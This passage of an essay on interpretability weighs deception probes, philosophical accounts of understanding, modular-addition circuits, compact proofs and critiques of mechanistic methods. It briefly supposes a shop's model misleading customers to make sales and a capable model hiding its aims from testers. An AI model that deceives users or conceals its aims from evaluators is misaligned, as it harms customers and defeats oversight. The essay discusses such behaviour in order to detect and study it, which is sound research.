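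False alarms are a problem even if the correlation holds. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the shop's answers is deceptive, and that a probe catches 73.2 per cent of these and flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it will flag about 73 deceptive and 999 honest ones, so only about 7 per cent of the answers it flags will be deceptive. Detectors catch fewer of the harder lies. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, none caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model.

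Engineers also can't tell from an alarm alone what they should do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine circuits that make a model withhold the home addresses of public figures, or respond to a report of chest pain by sending the user to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A concealment detector might flag both circuits, but engineers should probably keep them. To decide, they need to know what the model withholds and from whom, and they need a view about who is entitled to the information.

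Whether a correlation is enough depends on what the shop does when the probe raises an alarm and when it doesn't. The shop can use a weak probe to choose which answers an employee should compare with the data sheet. The comparison shows whether an answer was false, whatever the cause, and if it was, the customer gets a correction. Treating the absence of an alarm as proof that the model is honest would be a mistake. Retraining the model because of an alarm is also risky, because the right remedy depends on the cause. A clearer instruction would fix a misunderstanding, but it might do nothing about a model that misleads customers to make sales.

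## What counts as understanding a model

Suppose the shop's engineers correctly explain why the model told a customer that the phone was waterproof, and a manager files their explanation without being able to follow it. The shop now has an explanation, but the manager understands the model no better than before. Philosophers of science disagree about what she lacks, and their answers imply different goals for interpretability research.

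### Having an explanation and grasping it

Michael Strevens (2013) holds that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. Taking somebody's word that the explanation is correct does not count as grasping it. Kareem Khalifa treats grasping as scientific knowledge. On his view, people understand a phenomenon better if they know more of the correct explanation and can say why it is better than its rivals.

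Henk de Regt (2017) treats understanding as something like a skill. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating it exactly, and they understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with such a theory. Someone who pictures a gas as many small moving balls can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure. Similarly, someone who understands a circuit should be able to roughly predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar sentence before running it.

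Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) connects understanding with compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the idea with a pendulum. A person who can calculate its position over time from an equation and the pendulum's starting conditions does not need a long table of positions.

Catherine Elgin argues that an explanation can provide understanding even if parts of it are false. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no room and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law helps people understand real gases because its falsehoods hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Many interpretability results are false in a similar way. Wang and colleagues, for example, treat every head outside their circuit as if its output were always average. Strevens also accepts idealisations, because they indicate which factors make no difference. But he requires the rest of the explanation to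 be correct, whereas Elgin asks whether the whole is true enough for its purpose.

| Account | What it asks of an interpretability result |
|---|---|
| Strevens, Khalifa | The result is correct, and somebody follows it and knows why it beats its rivals |
| De Regt | Somebody can use it to see roughly what the network will do |
| Wilkenfeld | It is much shorter than the network, and somebody can recover the behaviour from it |
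| Elgin | It may be false, but only where that does not matter for the purpose |

These accounts suggest four practical tests. A person who understands a network should be able to predict its behaviour on new inputs, change that behaviour as intended, rebuild the function it computes, and prove something about how well it performs. However, someone can pass all four without understanding the network. They can predict its behaviour perfectly by running a copy, find a working steering direction by trial and error, rebuild the function by training a second network on the first one's outputs, and prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Passing a test is therefore evidence of understanding only if the person used an explanation of the network to pass it.

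### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-understood networks do clock arithmetic, or addition modulo 12, in which 10 + 5 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They gave it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network memorised these quickly, and after about 10,000 rounds of training it also began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

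They concluded that the network uses trigonometry. Let P be the number at which counting starts again, let k be a whole number called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Place each input on a circle, so that a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb), sin(wb).
2. Combine the two points with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

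sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

3. Give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

We can check 10 + 5 on an ordinary clock, where P = 12. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Ten is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and five is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The second step gives

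cosine of the sum = 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0,

sine of the sum = (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, after rounding.

This is the point at 90 degrees, or three o'clock. In the third step, the answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87.

That is a narrow lead, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score 0.998. A second frequency widens the lead. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

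Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. The network's values rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a noticeable strength in the layer that reads the inputs, and later layers made significant use of five of them. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, almost exactly reproduced the weights that turn the MLP's activations into scores. Along those directions, the activations closely matched the sines and cosines of a + b that the second step requires. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

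They also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores made it clearly worse, and removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70 per cent. In a partial version of the rebuilding test, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple trigonometric formulas. The error rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

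The account also allowed Nanda and colleagues to track the five frequencies during training. They found that the general algorithm formed gradually from about round 1,400 to round 9,400, while performance on new sums stayed poor. Performance improved suddenly only when the memorised answers faded, but the researchers could not have predicted when this would happen.

### The same circle with a different algorithm

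Similar networks do not always learn this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, used the algorithm above, called the Clock. The other had fixed attention shares, so attention could not help to multiply the inputs. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

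The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. For 10 and 5 on the clock face, the midpoint is at 225 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The two algorithms give the answer c these scores:

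Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 and 7 + 8 both equal 3, and the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.26 for 10 + 5, because the inputs are far apart, and 0.97 for 7 + 8. If the inputs are opposite, such as 9 and 3 or 8 and 2, the midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever the sum is, so it can't be used to find the sum.

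The network with fixed attention showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles, it answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly and failed when the inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles it answered 91.4 per cent correctly, because each circle works at some of the distances where the others fail. For a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores.

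The Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the same network. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have accepted that as a reasonable fit with some noise, and the circles, which both networks have, would have seemed to confirm it. Khalifa's requirement that people compare an explanation with its rivals helps here, because the extra factor gave Zhong and colleagues a prediction that distinguishes the two accounts.

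Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others that did not use circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm describes all of these networks. If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, but predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong still requires knowing which version it uses.

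### What the trigonometry leaves out

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's activations contain the sines and cosines of a + b, but not how the MLP produces them. Its neurons add up weighted inputs and turn negative results into zero, whereas the trigonometric identities require multiplying one input's cosine by the other's. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this left the MLP a black box. Zhong and colleagues had described the MLP of the network with fixed attention by listing its response to every input, but this list doesn't compress anything. The 2024 paper describes the MLP as doing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips, with each neuron contributing one strip.

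The algorithm also does not explain why the network learned its five frequencies when others would have worked, and it applies only to this kind of sum. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the approach to other operations, such as combining two ways of rearranging a set of objects, and had to replace the sines and cosines with more general mathematics. Their account is one of the two contradictory ones that led Ayonrinde and Jaburi to compare explanatory virtues.

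*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found this trigonometry in a different kind of network. Image generators trained to do modular addition with pictures of the numbers developed periodic features that combine through the same identities. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of small transformers, but mathematicians already had the formulas for this task. Researchers have no such formulas to look for when they try to explain how a model writes a polite refusal.

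### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring understanding by what it lets people prove. They trained 151 small transformers on a task even simpler than modular addition, outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

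A single attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 40, 39, 12 and 5, then 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest, so the network answers 40.

Proving how accurate a network is without knowing its mechanism requires running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who knows the mechanism can treat many inputs together. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. They wrote 102 proof strategies and measured each proof's length by the arithmetic it needs. They also estimated how many quantities each strategy leaves unexplained, meaning that they still have to be read off the network because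 the account does not fix them. The table gives four of the strategies, with averages over the 151 networks.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| The network's division into separate routes | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Most of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
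| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer quantities unexplained, which supports the idea that they require more understanding, but they also gave weaker guarantees. To shorten a proof, Gross and colleagues replaced parts of the network with simpler ones, for instance by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplification was closer to the truth for the network in question. A proof can therefore be used to evaluate an explanation as well as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising because it accounts for many explanatory virtues at once.

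The main obstacle is noise. A proof has to allow for the worst possible values of whatever it leaves unexplained. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They also could not shorten much of the part of the proof that deals with copying.

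A weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence that people have misunderstood a network, since worst-case accounting may have weakened it. A short proof does not show that anyone understands the network, either. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, which is unsurprising because they had worked out the mechanism first. The method measures how much computation an explanation saves, which fits Wilkenfeld's account well, provided a person can hold the explanation in mind.

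### Tidy results from a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the 6502, a chip that has about 3,500 transistors and was used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

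Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. By the reasoning of many brain studies, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed could be called a "Donkey Kong transistor". But a transistor does a tiny job, such as helping to add two binary digits, that isn't specific to any game. They also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the pixel that the chip had just drawn, much as some brain cells respond to light, though the transistors do not process images in any interesting sense. These results were orderly and repeatable, but none of them would have led a reader to the chip's actual design, with its registers, arithmetic unit and clock.

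An obvious objection is that a method that fails on a microprocessor could still work on a brain, because the two are so different. Engineers designed the chip to carry out exact instructions in order, and one broken part can stop it, whereas brains learn and can often work around damage. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* recommends trained networks as a better test, since they resemble brains more closely and researchers can still observe and change everything in them.

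Another objection is that the experiment tested too coarse a behaviour. Starting a game involves thousands of different instructions, so it was a poor candidate for a behaviour with its own mechanism. An experimenter who varied the instructions and recorded which transistors mattered for addition but not for moving data would have had a better chance of finding the arithmetic unit.

Both objections are reasonable, but neither justifies the inference from "the game fails without this part" to "this part is for the game". Interpretability researchers make the same inference when they name an attention head after the task that ablating it disrupts. Without claiming that brains are like chips, Jonas and Kording argued that scientists should test their methods where they know the right answer, as Korznikov and colleagues did by giving sparse autoencoders artificial data.

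### Whether people can understand what networks learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is a conjecture that the obstacles are not permanent. In their account, people don't yet understand some of the concepts a network uses, but could learn them with effort and good teaching. Others might be what they call alien concepts, which matter to the network's behaviour but which nobody could translate into human terms. The strong version of the principle is that people can understand everything important in a network's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

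They don't argue that either version is true, but they suggest what an argument might look like. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other of the same class, given enough time, notes and tools.

The analogy has a weakness, because a person with pencil and paper could already simulate a language model by doing its arithmetic, and this would not help them understand it. De Regt's account explains why, since they could not see what the model would do without carrying out the whole calculation. Any argument for the principle has to show that people can grasp the network's concepts, not just follow its steps.

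Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field needs at least the weak version. They do not see how the research could proceed if most of a model's concepts were alien. This seems right if the goal is to explain whole models. A researcher who wants to explain one harmful behaviour needs only the concepts behind that behaviour to be understandable.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambition to understand AI models mechanistically. They regard the models as complex systems, in which a huge number of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part reveals. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by following each molecule. They also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, engineers could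 presumably have built a far smaller model. A shorter description might capture the typical cases, but it would lose the unusual ones, where many of the dangers are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, does one task, and the components they found did less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and strengthening or weakening those patterns.

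The argument about size resembles Lillicrap and Kording's and, like theirs, is weaker against an account of a single behaviour. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. The Pizza account predicts which sums will be difficult for a network, but nobody has an equally exact account of a large model's behaviour. The top-down approach has the same problem, since a direction that tracks honesty in typical conversations may also fail in unusual ones.

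The 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes a more mathematical case for studying large-scale regularities. It calls for a "learning mechanics" that predicts averages and other summary statistics of training, and warns that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, it expects such a theory to support mechanistic work.

### Judging the work by its usefulness

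In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed a way to make progress without settling what understanding is. As Joshi and colleagues describe this pragmatic programme, researchers should start from an ultimate goal, such as making models safe, choose a measurable task on which success would bring them closer to it, and judge methods by how well they do on that task. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately or has clearly labelled features would not count as a success unless it also helped with something people need.

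This would have exposed some failures early. Joshi and colleagues agree that the usual internal scores are weak evidence of what a network has learned, and they note that researchers in explainable machine learning had long judged explanations by their use. But they object that doing well on a chosen task is informative only if the method has found something that also matters outside that task. Otherwise, the method may have found a shortcut that works on the test but fails at the real goal.

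Joshi and colleagues give several examples of methods that worked at first but did not generalize reliably. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when somebody rephrases the question, steering can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which causal quantity a method recovers and under what assumptions. Researchers would then know which assumption to check before relying on the method somewhere new.

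A pragmatist can reply that we can test the method on more tasks, including unfamiliar ones. That is good advice, but nobody can stage every situation in advance, especially one in which a capable model hides its aims. A causal guarantee, however, is only as reliable as its assumptions, and somebody still has to check those. Joshi and colleagues have the better argument about what justifies trust in a new setting, but the pragmatists are right that such trust isn't justified if an explanation never improves anyone's predictions or decisions.

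### When AI systems write the explanations

AI systems already write explanations of other AI systems, including descriptions of their features. In tests by Heap and colleagues, such descriptions often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Joshi and colleagues add that even a description that predicts a feature's activity well does not establish what the feature does in the network.

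Suppose that one AI system writes a ten-thousand-page account of a model and another confirms that it is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish believing a claim because one follows the reasons for it from believing it because its source, like an oracle, has usually been right. People who accepted the account because of the two systems' record would be treating them as oracles. This can be reasonable, since airline passengers also rely on a record and few of them could explain how the engine works. But somebody at the manufacturer can explain it and knows what to change when an engine fails. If only AI systems can follow the account, then on Strevens's view no person understands the model, however accurate the account is.

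Proofs are a partial exception. A computer can check a proof with a program simple enough for people to inspect, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. But people still have to understand what the proof establishes. "This network finds the largest of four numbers at least 95 per cent of the time" is easy to state exactly, but "This model does not deceive customers" is harder because people disagree about what deception requires. If an AI system chose the definition, it would settle the most important question itself.

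Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that people could end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human has. They hope people can learn this knowledge from machines, and some evidence suggests that this is possible. In a 2023 study that Joshi and colleagues cite, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who became better at solving positions that involved those concepts. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world, so the result is weak evidence about what other people could learn.

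The chess study suggests a way to test explanations written by AI. Researchers could give the explanation to one group of people and an equally plausible but false one to another, then ask both groups to predict what the model will do with new inputs. If the first group does no better, the explanation has not given them any understanding, even if another AI system scores it highly. Such experiments are too slow to run for every direction in a large sparse autoencoder, so people would have to decide which explanations are important enough to test on people.
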